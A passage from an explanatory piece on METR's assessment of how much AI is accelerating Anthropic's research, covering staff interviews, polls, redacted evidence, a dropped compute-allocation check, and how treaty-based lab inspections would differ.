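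When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which could explain the difference. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

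#### What the interviews added

Researchers explained to METR what the internal figures meant, and some described how AI was changing their work. According to Brinsa, one said that people used to skip some experiments when each took a day or two to build, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. A benchmark score could not have shown this, but an inspector could check the claim in the records by counting how many short experiments the team ran each month before and after it started using AI.

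Another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor behind the speedup, which is hard to reconcile with METR's guess of 80% for AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. METR couldn't have resolved this by asking a few more people, because an individual researcher can't observe what the company's progress would have been without AI. The researcher who described the skipped experiments had better evidence, having seen it happen.

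METR also saw the results of informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji. In October, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Like the fourfold figure from April's poll, it describes how much faster staff felt they were working, not how fast the company's models were improving.

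The clearest mismatch in the assessment was between Anthropic's public risk report from August and the private version. After comparing the public report with the private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted by Chan and Huamani. METR needed the private version to find this, but it didn't need interviews.

#### Redactions and a dropped check

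Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, but readers can't examine the details behind that finding.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them as a way to keep commercially valuable details from competitors. That reason is plausible, and probably a good one for some of the material. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

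Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it, so there is no sign that the company was suppressing an unwelcome result. But this division is one of three measures that Anthropic has published and says outside evaluators will monitor. The company chose which of its figures outsiders would check, and could change that choice partway through.

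#### How a treaty inspection would differ

Inspectors under a treaty would have a right to the records and interviews that METR received by invitation. A lab could object to a request, but it could not cancel part of the inspection, and someone other than the lab would have to decide whether the objection was valid.

Inspectors would also be asking a different question from METR, which wanted to know how fast the company was progressing. Benchmark scores and totals of computing power can help answer that. To find out whether people direct the research, an inspector needs to see individual runs, with their approvals and transcripts, and talk to the people responsible for them. Fifteen well-informed employees can explain how a lab trains its models, but fifteen random interviews at the invented lab of 4,000 would have only about a 4% chance of reaching any of the twelve people who knew about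 the automated project.

A lab facing penalties would have more reason to mislead inspectors. METR said after its 2025 review that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relied largely on data the company supplied. Treaty inspectors would have to extract more of the data themselves and, where possible, use sources outside the lab, such as a cloud provider's bills for rented chips.

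Inspectors might need to publish less than METR did. METR was trying to inform the public, so every redaction weakened its case to its readers. Inspectors could show their evidence to the governments that had signed the agreement and give the public only the conclusion. Publishing less would help protect the lab's secrets, but sharing the evidence would put them at risk, because one of those governments might be the lab's main foreign rival.

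Voluntary access is already moving some way towards this. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Even so, independence is hard to protect when evaluators work closely with the company. During preparation for the assessment or the assessment itself, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and later declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

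A treaty could bar inspectors from working for a lab for a year or two after inspecting it. METR acknowledged another pressure, that criticising a company's redactions might affect METR's future access. A treaty could remove this pressure by giving inspectors a legal right to return, even after a critical report.
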